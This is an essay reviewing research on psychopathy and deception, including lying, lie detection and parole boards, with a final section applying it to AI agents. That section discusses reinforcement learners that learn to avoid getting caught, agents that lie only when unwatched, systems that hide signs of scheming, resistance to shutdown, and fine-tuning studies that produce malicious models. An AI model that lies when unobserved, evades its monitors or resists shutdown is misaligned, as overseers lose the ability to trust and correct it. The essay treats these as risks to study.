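*Pants on fire* (Decrop and Docherty, 2024) reports that most people are generally honest, but around 5 per cent are prolific liars, some of whom lie for fun or for no reason. *What a tangled web we weave* (Jonason, Lyons and colleagues) surveyed 447 people and found that those higher in psychopathy reported telling more lies and lying for no reason, while those higher in narcissism reported lying for personal gain and being good at lying.

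Self-reports are a problematic way to study lying because liars may lie in their answers. *Dark personality traits and deception, and the short dark tetrad (SD4)* measured lying through behaviour instead. In the study, 751 people reported how many number puzzles they had solved. Anyone who claimed more than 13 was classed as a liar, because the remaining puzzles in this kind of task have no solution. Seventy-four people, or 9.9 per cent, lied. Their psychopathy scores averaged 16.4, compared with 14.2 for everyone else, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

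The correlation between psychopathy and lying was .15. The study's regression implies that someone two standard deviations above average in psychopathy had roughly a one-in-five chance of lying, about twice the one-in-eleven chance for an average scorer. Sadism predicted lying about as well (.16), and Machiavellianism and narcissism nearly as well, so the link is not specific to psychopathy.

In *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, Verschuere and in ´t Hout (2016) looked for compulsive lying in 50 violent offenders from three Dutch forensic institutions. The men described their own psychopathic traits on a questionnaire and answered simple yes-or-no questions on a computer, such as "Is it 2014?". Before each question, a symbol told them to lie, tell the truth or choose for themselves. They started with 5 euros and lost 5 cents for each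 wrong button and 20 cents for each slow answer. Lying makes people slower and less accurate, so Verschuere and in ´t Hout reasoned that a man who kept choosing to lie was doing so despite the consequences.

The men chose to lie on 22 per cent of the free trials, and 42 per cent of the men never lied. Those with stronger grandiose and manipulative traits lied more (r = .35). The top third on these traits lied on 31 per cent of the free trials and the bottom third on 10 per cent. Callousness was much more weakly related to lying (r = .13), and that correlation could easily be due to chance.

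This was probably not compulsion, because the penalty was tiny. The men made errors on 32 per cent of the trials where they had to lie and 18 per cent of those where they had to tell the truth. The extra errors cost an average of 0.7 cents per question, so a man who lied on all 40 free trials would lose about 28 cents more than one who never lied, plus any extra fines for slowness. Some of the men may have been willing to lose a few cents to make a dull task more interesting. The result is also partly circular, since three of the questionnaire's scales measure lying, manipulation and dishonest charm.

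### Discomfort and mental effort

People high in psychopathy seem to mind lying less, by their own account. *The Dark Tetrad and academic dishonesty*, a review of research on cheating in education, describes two studies in which people with dark traits reported more positive emotions when they lied. In one, they also reported less negative emotion and less mental strain. In the other, people high in psychopathy said they put slightly more effort into their lies. These answers are compatible, because a person can find lying easy and still put effort into it.

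Mental strain is easier to check than emotion, because a harder task takes longer and produces more mistakes. The Dutch offenders took an average of 1,525 milliseconds to lie and 1,422 to tell the truth, a difference of about a tenth of a second. If psychopaths were natural liars, the extra time and errors from lying should shrink as psychopathy rises. Total psychopathy scores correlated at −.11 with the extra time and −.07 with the extra errors. With 50 men, the margin of error around −.11 runs from about −.38 to .17, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

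Callous men at first seemed to make fewer extra errors when lying (a correlation of −.29), but this result came largely from two men with extreme callousness scores. Without them the correlation fell to −.22 and was no longer significant, and Verschuere and in ´t Hout conclude that there is no real association. That conclusion is somewhat too firm. The remaining correlation is still about three times the −.07 for total psychopathy, and removing the two most callous men from a study of callousness discards the people of most interest. It would take a larger sample to settle the question.

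The task was also very artificial. Nobody was listening, there was no story to keep consistent, and the lie was always the opposite of a plain fact. A swindler's work is harder because he has to invent details, remember them and watch his victim's face.

Brain scans don't provide clearer evidence that lying is effortless for people high in psychopathic traits. In *Associations between psychopathic traits and brain activity during instructed false responding*, Glenn, Han and colleagues (2017) scanned 16 people while they gave true or false answers about facts, including facts about their own lives. The associations between psychopathic traits and brain activity tended to be stronger when people falsified information about crimes. The researchers link their findings to work in which people high in psychopathic traits sometimes show more brain activity than others. The sample is too small to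 rely on, and more activity doesn't necessarily mean more effort.

### Whether they are harder to catch

Most people are poor at spotting lies, so testing whether some people lie better than others requires a sensitive measure. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, put 75 adults in groups of five. Each person spoke for 20 to 30 seconds at a time on topics such as animal testing, and a tablet told them whether to give their real opinion or the opposite. The other four judged whether the speaker was lying. Each person made eight true and eight false statements, and the best performers won £50 prizes.

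The researchers scored each speaker with a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which is different from d:

d′ = z(share of lies that listeners call lies) − z(share of truths that listeners call lies)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. If listeners judge 60 per cent of a woman's lies and 40 per cent of her true statements to be lies, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5. If they can't tell her lies from her true statements, d′ is zero, so a good liar has a low d′. The speakers' mean d′ was 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.50.

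Wright and colleagues scored credibility separately. Some people sound honest whatever they say, and others always sound shifty. Listeners believe each person's lies as often as their truths, so both kinds of speaker have a d′ of zero, but those who sound honest deceive listeners far more often. The table shows how five traits correlated with performance, with asterisks marking statistically significant correlations.

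| Trait | How easily listeners spotted the lies (d′) | How dishonest the person seemed in general | How well the person spotted others' lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −.06 | .05 | −.06 |
| Machiavellianism | −.10 | −.10 | −.03 |
| Narcissism | .05 | .18 | −.15 |
| Thinking lies acceptable | −.25* | −.09 | −.02 |
| Self-deception | .13 | .26* | −.20 |

Psychopathy scores were almost unrelated to any of these skills. With 75 people, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −.06 runs from about −.29 to .17, so high scorers could be somewhat better or worse at lying. But a large advantage in lying should have shown up. The participants were healthy volunteers who filled in a short questionnaire, and few of them are likely to have been near the cutoff on the PCL-R.

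People who thought lying was acceptable were slightly better at it. This result is less secure than its statistical significance suggests, because the study correlated five traits with four measures of performance. Two of the 20 correlations were significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

Researchers have also tested offenders, who score higher on psychopathy. Klaver, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Psychopathy and deception detection using indirect measures*, showed 444 students videos of male offenders telling one true and one invented story about crimes. Overall, the students did no better than chance at picking the true story. But offenders rated as psychopathic on the PCL-R were less successful at deceiving them than the other offenders. The students also found the psychopathic offenders less credible when they lied, and thought these men were thinking harder.

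The large number of students gives a precise measure of how each offender came across, but the result also depends on how many offenders there were and how typical they were. Still, the result points in the opposite direction from the popular belief.

*Psychopathy and Nonverbal Indicators of Deception in Offenders* (2007) describes a study in which researchers coded videos of 45 male offenders telling true and made-up stories about crimes. While lying, the more psychopathic men spoke faster, blinked more and moved their heads more. Those with strong interpersonal traits of psychopathy talked more, hesitated more and overestimated their ability to lie. So the more psychopathic men gave more signs of lying, although a listener would have to know which signs to look for.

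High scorers lie often but don't become good at it. Wright and colleagues favour practice as an explanation of skill at lying, and the Dutch data fit this loosely, since lying slowed men less if they chose to lie more often (r = −.38). But this could also be because men who find lying easy choose to do it more, or because those who lied more got more practice at the task itself. Outside the laboratory, practice may teach liars little, because people who see through a lie often keep quiet out of politeness or caution. High scorers may learn especially slowly, since they are worse than others at learning from losses unless the stakes are high.

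According to Wright and colleagues, the few earlier studies suggest that people high in psychopathy claim to be better than others at deceiving people but may not be. A systematic review by Semrad, Scott-Parker and Nagel, *Personality traits of a good liar*, suggests that seeming honest may matter most for lying well. There is little research on the question, and the studies measure skill in different ways.

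The same figures suggest how high scorers might still gain a lot by lying. In Wright's groups, listeners judged 51.5 per cent of statements correctly and called 52.5 per cent true. Since half the statements were lies, they believed about 51 per cent of the lies and 54 per cent of the truths. These listeners knew that someone might be lying, and people in ordinary life are usually less suspicious. At that rate, someone with no talent for lying who tells ten lies can expect about five to be believed. The other five or so matter little if he is dealing with strangers, but a great deal if he has to go on living among the people he lied to. This fits Mealey's theory of cheats who keep moving.

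### Faking psychological tests

Clinicians and researchers worry that deception could distort the measurement of psychopathy itself. People may "fake good" by making themselves look healthier and more virtuous than they are, or "fake bad" by inventing symptoms to win an insanity plea or better treatment. Test designers add questions to try to catch both. Someone who claims never to have told a small lie is probably faking good, and someone who reports bizarre symptoms that real patients hardly ever have may be faking bad.

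Ray, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles*, pooled correlations between scores on questions meant to detect distorted responses and scores on two families of psychopathy questionnaires. They found 82 suitable articles, but only three reported the correlations, so they asked the other research teams for theirs. This gave them 45 studies. Because most of the correlations were unpublished, journals' preference for striking results is unlikely to have distorted them.

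Psychopathy correlated at −.11 with faking good and .27 with faking bad. For Factor 2 traits alone, the correlations were −.16 and .32. People high in psychopathy therefore do not usually exaggerate their virtues on these questionnaires, which the researchers see as some reassurance about self-report measures.

Even a few successful fakers would help produce the negative correlation that Ray and colleagues found between psychopathy and faking-good scores, so that correlation is only partly reassuring. A very manipulative man who wants to look good might deny being callous and reckless, which lowers his psychopathy score, and claim many virtues, which raises his faking-good score. Ratings by other people are better evidence, and they agree fairly well with self-reports.

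The positive correlation with faking bad is also ambiguous, because people who are in real distress or reading carelessly can endorse strange symptoms too. The correlation was higher for Factor 2, which goes with more depression and carelessness, so some of the people who endorsed these symptoms may not have been faking.

Ray and colleagues describe two early studies in which psychopathy scores had no significant relation to success in feigning mental illness. In one of them, by Edens and colleagues, high scorers said they were more willing to feign illness and more confident of getting away with it.

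Evidence from court-ordered assessments is similar. Kucharski and colleagues found that psychopaths scored higher on several measures of faking, and that Factor 1 helped predict whom those measures would classify as fakers, though not accurately. But such measures detect only unsuccessful fakers. A group with many detected fakers might also contain many undetected ones, or its members might just fake more often and do it badly. The experiments on success at deception favour the second explanation.

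### Why psychopathic prisoners might win release

Decisions by real officials should be more informative than laboratory tasks if those tasks are too artificial. Conditional release lets a prisoner serve part of a sentence outside under supervision, usually after a board has reviewed his case. Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, examined the files of 310 men in Canadian federal custody. Psychopathic offenders were 2.5 times as likely as the others to succeed when they applied for release. The pattern held across types of offence. Porter and colleagues had predicted this result because they expected psychopathic offenders to put on a performance for the board.

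The size of the effect depends on whether "2.5 times as likely" refers to probability or odds. If 20 per cent of ordinary applicants succeed, multiplying that probability by 2.5 gives 50 per cent. If the figure refers to odds, as it often does in this kind of research, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2.5:4, which is a probability of about 38 per cent. Either would be a large advantage, and this finding is the best evidence that psychopathic people persuade officials to decide in their favour.

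Charm is one possible cause, but psychopathic men may also apply for early release more often. If every application has a 20 per cent chance of success, a man who applies three times has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of succeeding at least once, which makes him about 2.4 times as likely to get out early as a man who applies once. If the study counted men who ever succeeded rather than the success rate per application, the number of applications alone could produce a difference of this size. Men with long criminal histories have also served more sentences, which gives them more chances to apply.

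The checklist itself could create part of the link between psychopathy and success with release boards, because one item adds as many as two points for breaking the conditions of an earlier release. For example, two men might each score 28 on the other items. One persuaded a board to release him, broke the conditions and went back to prison, so he scores 30 and counts as psychopathic. No board released the other man, so he scores 28 and counts as non-psychopathic. A researcher looking at their files would find that the psychopathic man had been more successful with the board. This problem disappears only if the raters scored the men before their applications or left the item out.

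Differences in age, length of sentence, behaviour in custody and completed treatment programmes could also matter. To isolate the effect of deception, researchers would have to compare men who were alike in these respects and, ideally, play recordings of their hearings to judges who knew nothing else about them. If the judges favoured the psychopathic men, the men's performance at the hearing would be the likely explanation.

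The release finding can be consistent with the laboratory results. Someone may be no better than average at hiding a lie and still do well before a board, because he talks readily about his plans, promises whatever the board wants to hear and isn't embarrassed when it doubts him. Babiak's managers similarly got good ratings for communication. Winning release is also a short-term success. Porter and colleagues expected psychopathic sexual offenders to do badly after release, and other research links psychopathy strongly to reoffending.

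### What high scorers notice about other people

A manipulator has to know what other people see, believe and want. People high in psychopathy show little impairment on most tests of this ability, which helped create the image of the psychopath as a predator who can read everyone. In 2018 Drayton and colleagues published a study that used a subtler test with 106 men in a high-security prison.

Each picture showed a figure and some dots, and the figure could not always see all of them. The researchers told the prisoner whether to answer for himself or for the figure, gave him a number, and asked whether that many dots were visible from that point of view. When the two views differ, for example because the prisoner sees two dots and the figure sees one, most people take longer to answer for themselves than when the views agree. The figure's view is irrelevant to the answer, but they register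 it without meaning to. Their own view also slows them down when they answer for the figure.

Men with higher PCL-R scores were less distracted by the figure's view when answering for themselves, but as distracted as other prisoners by their own view when answering for the figure. Drayton and colleagues take this as a sign that psychopaths do not automatically take another person's perspective. When the task required it, they did so no worse than other prisoners, which would explain why untimed tests that ask directly about other people's minds often find no difference.

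Another interpretation is that a figure looking left draws the eye left, as an arrow would, and that the less distracted men were ignoring this cue, not failing to think about a mind. That would fit Newman's theory that people high in psychopathy miss information outside their current goal. Repeating the experiment with arrows in place of the figure could help decide between the two interpretations. Byrnes also suggests, without much confidence, that most people get into the habit of thinking about other minds because it feels good, and that some psychopaths never acquire it because it doesn't feel good to them.

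On any of these accounts, a high scorer can work out what someone else is thinking but does it mainly when he has a reason to. This made high scorers less distractible in the dot task, and it may help a negotiator hold out for a better price because the other side's distress doesn't trouble him. But it could also hurt a high scorer, because useful clues to what someone is thinking often appear when nobody is looking for them. A salesman concentrating on his pitch may miss the moment when a customer becomes suspicious.

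Lie detection is a fair test of what people notice without being prompted, and a prison study suggests that more psychopathic prisoners are worse at it. *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study, in which a team led by Laura Visu-Petra and Andreea Turi used Wright's group game with 80 people in a maximum-security prison and 60 people in the community. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores were worse at telling lies from truths, as were those who were more aggressive or had trouble identifying their own feelings. In the community group, dark traits made no difference.

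In Wright's study, people who lied well were also better at detecting other people's lies (r = −.47, negative because better judges told lies that were harder to spot). This gives limited support to the idea that it takes a liar to catch a liar. Visu-Petra and Turi found a modest link between the two skills in the community and none in prison, so people who practise deception in a hostile place don't necessarily learn to recognise it. Visu-Petra and Turi's study was small, however, and the prisoners described their own personalities.

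### Short games and long ones

The value of deceiving people depends on whether you will meet them again. The prisoner's dilemma, the game Mealey used, shows this most simply. The table lists the points one player receives.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player cheats | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, a player always scores more by cheating than by cooperating. If the partner cooperates until the player cheats and then cheats in every later round, a player who always cooperates gets 3n points over n rounds. A player who always cheats gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or n + 4 in total.

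| Rounds | Always cooperate | Always cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 14 |

Cheating from the start earns more than cooperating in a one-round game, the same over two rounds and far less over ten. In a game of exactly ten rounds, a player can do better than by always cooperating if he cooperates nine times and cheats in the last round. This earns him 27 + 5 = 32 points, unless his partner expects it and cheats first.

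In real life people seldom know which meeting will be the last. Suppose that after each round there is a 90 per cent chance of another, so the average game lasts ten rounds. The expected totals are 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 for always cooperating and 5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 14 for always cheating. Even a player with no concern for his partner should therefore cooperate.

An impatient player may reason correctly and still cheat. If he counts each round as worth half as much as the one before, then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 replaces 0.9 in both calculations. Cooperating is then worth 3 / 0.55, or 5.5, and cheating is worth 5 + 0.45 / 0.55, or 5.8, so he takes the 5 points now and loses the partner's cooperation. Callousness does not explain the difference between him and the patient player, because both care equally little about their partner.

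Concern for others matters when a player has nothing to gain later by cooperating now. Suppose he counts each of his partner's points as worth a fraction *a* of one of his own. In a single round with a cooperating partner, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* to him and cheating is worth 5, so he cooperates if *a* is more than two thirds. For the same reason, he doesn't cheat in the last round of a longer game. Ingrid, the patient landlord, lacks this concern, so in a ten-round game she would cooperate for nine rounds and cheat in the tenth.

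Laboratory games don't always test this kind of foresight, even when they have many rounds. PsyPost's *Brain wave monitoring reveals how psychopathic traits disrupt trust and reward* describes an experiment in which 44 people, half with very high and half with very low psychopathic traits, played 150 rounds of a trust game. In each round, a player either kept some money or passed it to a partner, who could share the proceeds or take everything. High scorers passed the money on about 53 per cent of the time, and low scorers nearly 62 per cent.

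The players thought their partners were human, but a computer had fixed the replies so that trust led to a fair split half the time and a total loss the other half. A player's choices could not improve later replies. On average, a player therefore gained by passing the money on only if the fair split gave him more than twice what he would have had by keeping it. The high scorers trusted less, but the experiment can't show whether they would have damaged a relationship with a partner who remembered how they had behaved.

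The difference between short and long games also applies to bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share 10 pounds, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A person who cares only about money should accept an offer of 1 pound in a single game. Many people would refuse because they find the offer insulting, while someone who doesn't feel insulted would accept and gain a pound.

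If the same two people play ten times, a responder who calmly accepts every offer of 1 pound gives his partner no reason to offer more, and he finishes with 10 pounds. One who refuses the first two offers, and so persuades his partner to offer 4 pounds from then on, finishes with 32. Anger leads most people to refuse low offers without any planning. A callous person who feels no anger can get the same result by refusing on purpose, but he has to give up 2 pounds now to get 32 later, and someone who discounts future rewards steeply will accept the 1 pound offers.

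## What carries over from psychopathy to an artificial agent

Byrnes's prediction about machines doesn't depend on the evidence about human psychopathy. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* uses "ruthless sociopath" as a label for an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its goals and doesn't care who lives or dies. The human evidence could still suggest how such an agent would behave, but only as far as the agent resembles a person.

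### Byrnes's argument

If an AI founded and ran an innovative company for years without help, something would have to explain how it found the right actions, because random actions would almost never achieve this. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

The first is consequentialism, by which Byrnes means that the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning works this way. A program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, by any means its designers haven't ruled out. If the reward is for making a person happy, the program can get it by drugging them. If lying is penalized, the penalty applies only when someone detects the lie, so the program learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that people who built such systems in the 2010s know this from experience. He is happy for a chess program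 to be ruthless, but not a system that acts freely in the world.

The second explanation is imitation. Language models first learn to predict human writing, and Byrnes thinks nearly all their abilities come from that stage. Most people aren't ruthless, so a system that copies them isn't ruthless by default. But he doubts that imitation can take a system far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find whole new sciences. He thinks that errors would pile up unless the models tested new ideas by their consequences and kept the ones that worked, and that over the centuries, what they learned from those tests would outweigh what they had copied from people. He concludes that superintelligence will come either from another kind of system or from language models that developers have changed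 into consequentialists. In both cases he expects ruthlessness unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

Several readers doubt that imitation and consequentialism are the only options. One suggests that a model could interpret new experience through the values it already has, as people do, while developers keep training its character. This reader thinks the model would more likely than not stay nice. Byrnes replies that people who expect this seldom explain where the new training data would come from.

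Another reader points out that humans pursue goals well enough to build a civilisation, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and credits the social drives that evolution gave them. He takes the human example as a strong hint that a kind and powerful machine is possible, but not as proof, because kindness might require growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed. This narrows his claim considerably, to one that goal-seeking leads to ruthlessness when the goals leave other people out. When he says "by default", he is therefore partly predicting that developers will fail to give machines goals that include other people.

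Byrnes also says he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a system by reinforcement learning alone, from a random starting point, and the result wasn't psychopathic.

### How far ahead an agent looks

People high in psychopathy often neglect their own futures, mainly because they are disinhibited. In reinforcement learning, designers choose how much the future counts by setting one number, the discount factor *g*, between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise

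V = r₀ + g·r₁ + g²·r₂ + g³·r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The weights 1, g, g² and the rest add up to 1 / (1 − g), which engineers treat as the agent's effective horizon. With g = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, and with g = 0.999 it is 1,000 steps. This is true whatever the reward says about other people.

Suppose an agent can cheat a partner for 1 point now, or keep the partner and receive 50 points after 500 steps. With a discount factor g of 0.99, the 50 points are worth 0.33 points now, so the agent cheats. With g = 0.999, they are worth about 30, so it keeps the partner. Neither version cares about the partner, but raising g has changed the agent from one resembling Cleckley's patients to one resembling Ingrid, the patient landlord.

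This kind of discounting also avoids a human weakness. A person who discounts steeply may plan to wait for 100 dollars, then take an earlier 50 when the moment comes. For the machine, delaying both offers by the same number of steps multiplies their values by the same factor, so its preference between them never changes and it has no such reason to abandon its plan.

The discount factor determines how much distant rewards matter, not how skilled the agent is at reaching them. How long the horizon is in real time also depends on the length of a step, since 1,000 steps last about 17 minutes at one a second and nearly three years at one a day. Designers can also choose a short horizon.

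Customers want systems that finish long jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These are the company's estimates of its own products. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software task that a system completes with a 50 per cent success rate, and found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Task length is an uneven measure of difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

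Such figures measure how long the work would take a person, not how far ahead the system weighs consequences. An agent could finish a day's programming without caring what happens the next day. But the figures do show that machines are getting better at sustained work, which many people high in psychopathy fail at. The danger from an artificial agent's planning is therefore greater than the human case suggests.

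### Punishment

People high in psychopathy tend to learn poorly from punishment. A standard reinforcement learner has no such weakness, because a penalty is a low number on the same scale as the rewards. If designers added 10 to every reward in a task that never ends, the value of every plan would rise by 10 / (1 − g), where g is the discount factor, and the agent would choose as before. Losing 5 instead of gaining 5 therefore affects its choices in the same way as gaining 5 instead of 15.

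This makes a machine easier to correct than a psychopath, as long as its overseers see what it does. Suppose a lie gains the agent 2 points and loses it 5 if someone detects it. If the chance of detection is *p*, lying is worth 2 − 5*p* on average, so the agent gains by lying whenever *p* is below 40 per cent. An agent that can tell when someone is checking will lie only when no one is, whereas a man who ignores punishment gives himself away sooner or later. Judging machines by the human case therefore leads us to overestimate the danger from one that is closely watched and underestimate it from one that can tell when nobody is watching.

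### Thrill, status and boredom

A swindler high in psychopathy may steal for excitement, boast about it, and drop a profitable scheme because it bores him. A machine would have these motives only if its designers put them in or it copied them from people. Without them, it has fewer reasons to wreck its own plans and no reason to be cruel for fun, so judging it by human psychopaths would underestimate its competence and overestimate its malice. One forum commenter hopes that a psychopathic AI would soon tire of mistreating people and look for something more interesting, but that would happen only if the machine could get bored as people do.

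In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes discusses which human drives to give an AI. He would leave out pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the urge to pick fights. He is also wary of the desire for status, because a superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. A vain executive can't rewrite people's minds, so the desire for status would be more dangerous in a machine than in a person.

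### Speed, copies and equals

The human case understates the danger from an artificial agent in one respect, because a psychopath has only one body and has to sleep. Byrnes argues that anyone who could build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann could almost certainly run a million of them, thinking faster than people and sharing whatever they learned. He also calculates that if Jeff Bezos earned 250 billion dollars, a hundred AIs of his ability could in principle earn 25 trillion over 20 years. That figure doesn't account for competition, since a hundred AIs couldn't each found Amazon, but the general point is sound.

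Copies of an artificial agent might also escape a limit on human cheats, which Mealey thought stay rare because they do badly when they meet each other. Two copies that want the same state of the world have no reason to compete. But if each copy wants the reward for itself, they are rivals and the limit applies. One reader calls shared goals "quite a big 'if'", and Byrnes has no firm view on which kind of goal to expect.

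The largest difference may be that psychopaths live among people about as powerful as they are, while an artificial agent might not. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90 per cent chance of another round, a patient player with no concern for his partner can expect 30 points if he cooperates and 14 if he cheats. Cheating earns him 5 points in the first round but only 1 in each later round, because his partner turns against him. If he were powerful enough to earn *x* points a round alone, cheating would bring 5 + 9*x*, which exceeds 30 once *x* is above about 2.8. Patience would then no longer give him a reason to cooperate.

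Byrnes presents both sides of this worry in an imagined dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, and that an agent too powerful to be caught would lack this deterrent. The optimist answers that people also act from pride, and may care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whose opinion no amount of power can change. The pessimist replies that people with unchecked power do start behaving badly. Byrnes went back and forth on the question for a long time. Studies of psychopathy can't settle it, because almost everyone in them could be sacked, shunned or arrested.

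Other readers of the 2026 essay think human experience gives grounds for optimism. One says that exploiting his friends in secret would fail "massively", because people are good at reading each other and keeping up two stories takes effort. Another expects cooperative agents, human and artificial, to recognise ruthless ones and refuse to deal with them. The evidence on lying partly supports these readers, since people high in psychopathy are no better than others at hiding lies.

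Byrnes answers that keeping two stories apart is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He says lying is emotionally draining for most people but not for sociopaths. The Dutch offenders are mild evidence against him, because lying slowed the more psychopathic men about as much as the others, so some of the difficulty seems to be mental rather than emotional. But a delay that small would hardly matter for a fast machine.

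Overseers may learn to read a machine's internal workings, which nobody can do with a swindler. To that extent, the danger is smaller than the human case suggests. Byrnes grants that this matters but expects it to help little. He thinks that if developers found signs of scheming and started again with the same method, they would get the same result, and that if they trained against the signs, the system would learn to hide them.

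### What language models copy

Language models need separate treatment because imitation shapes so much of what they do. They could resemble psychopaths by copying them, without ruthlessly pursuing results. Researchers first looked for this resemblance by giving models psychologists' questionnaires for people. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that all but one of the models scored at or below the human norm for psychopathy. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) compares models with 7,863 people and reports that the models typically scored lower on psychopathy than on Machiavellianism or narcissism, and that many answered inconsistently.

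Language models' scores on these self-report questionnaires mean little. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) concludes that such self-descriptions are neither reliable nor valid for language models, and *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) notes that the questionnaires are built on the assumption that respondents can introspect and have stable inner states. It is hard to say what would count as a true answer to "I act on impulse" for a program that runs only when prompted. Both papers instead record what the model chooses in realistic scenarios, which is an improvement, although choosing in a written scenario is still different from acting.

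In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, or briefly trained them further, on computer code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The Common Reader describes a version that used only number sequences, many containing numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Afterwards the model praised extremist ideas and suggested that AI should enslave humans. It did so more often when a question resembled the training format, whereas clinicians expect psychopathy to appear in most parts of a person's life.

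In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to produce the traits by fine-tuning seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaires for psychopathy, Machiavellianism or narcissism, always supplying the darkest answer. They then gave the models a different questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, and moral dilemmas. The last row of the table gives the share of harmful acts the models endorsed in dilemmas where the harm did too little good to justify it.

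| | Before training | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.44 | 3.60 |
| Unjustified harm endorsed | 22% | 50% | 54% |

The psychopathy training also raised the average number of self-serving lies from 1.03 to 1.53 out of 3. Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models mirror human antisocial profiles, but the table suggests a less specific effect. Training on Machiavellianism raised the psychopathy score more than training on psychopathy did, and every dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism whatever its training. One reason may be that OpenAI's usage rules blocked 20 of the 64 psychopathy items for its models. Another may be that training on any of these questionnaires brings out much the same generally antisocial character.

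Whether this villain is the clinical psychopath or the one in films depends on which other traits accompany the coldness. Many of the offenders in clinical studies are impulsive, learn badly from losses and carry out their plans poorly, while the film version is cunning and composed. Lulla and colleagues reasonably left out the gambling and risk-taking tasks, which need feedback over many turns and had predicted little in their human volunteers, but this means they did not test the models for the recklessness seen in clinical psychopathy. The models' high score for scheming and their willingness to harm fit the film version better. Their talk of enslaving humanity also fits it better than it fits a clinical psychopath who forges a cheque for a tiny sum.

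A plausible reason is that language models learn from writing, which presumably contains far more about famous and fictional killers than about the typical prisoner with a score of 30. Accounts of real killers are also distorted. People remember the serial killer Ted Bundy as handsome, charming and cold, but Larsen, the critic of the diagnosis, says Bundy's life shows delusions, substance misuse, low self-esteem and social awkwardness. A model that imitates the Bundy of popular books would be copying that inaccurate portrayal.

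*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) gives some reason to think that one psychopathic trait can increase in a model without the others. The researchers amplified internal activity linked to the dark traits and report more exploitation without more deception. One of their tests has only two items on deception, so by itself it could easily miss a change. If the result holds, it differs from both the checklist and the films, where exploiting people and lying to them go together.

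None of these systems is a good example of a capable agent without concern for others. Fine-tuning had made the models so prone to short answers that they were poor at following ordinary instructions. The experiments show how easily a model can take on a malicious character, which is a different danger from the ruthless search that worries Byrnes.

### Lessons for designers

The online essay whose talk of "deficits" annoyed Byrnes gives AI designers two rules. The first is that an AI should predict how each possible action would affect other people and use that prediction in its decision, with no option to skip this step. This rule comes from the prison experiment with dots, in which men high in psychopathy took another person's perspective only when the task required it. The second rule is that an AI must be able to learn from punishment. It draws on a 2004 passive avoidance experiment by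 James Blair and colleagues, in which psychopathic players learned to press for the winning numbers as well as the other players did, but kept pressing for the losing ones, however large the loss.

The second rule adds little for a standard reinforcement learner, which already treats losses and gains alike. The first leaves out the hard part. A decision that takes account of others might look like this:

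score = own reward + a × predicted effect on others

The rule makes the machine calculate the predicted effect on others every time. But if *a*, the weight given to that effect, is zero, the calculation changes nothing, and if *a* is negative, the machine prefers to harm others. People who score high on measures of psychopathy can usually work out what their victims feel when they need to, but they lack a reason to give those feelings any weight.

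*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* (Crable) describes a 2019 proposal by Antonio Damasio and Kingson Man, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California. A machine would treat certain internal quantities as its own health and try to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio says that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were happening to itself. The proposal addresses a weakness of systems that only perform sympathy, which human sociopaths can also do.

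Vulnerability alone can't be enough, though, because psychopaths feel pain, fall ill and can starve, and they still don't care about others. This design depends on the link between other people's harm and the machine's own balance. Designers would have to specify that link, which brings back the problem of the weight *a*. A machine that guards its own health would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Crable reports that threatening an AI with shutdown could teach it to avoid detection, and the same could happen here.

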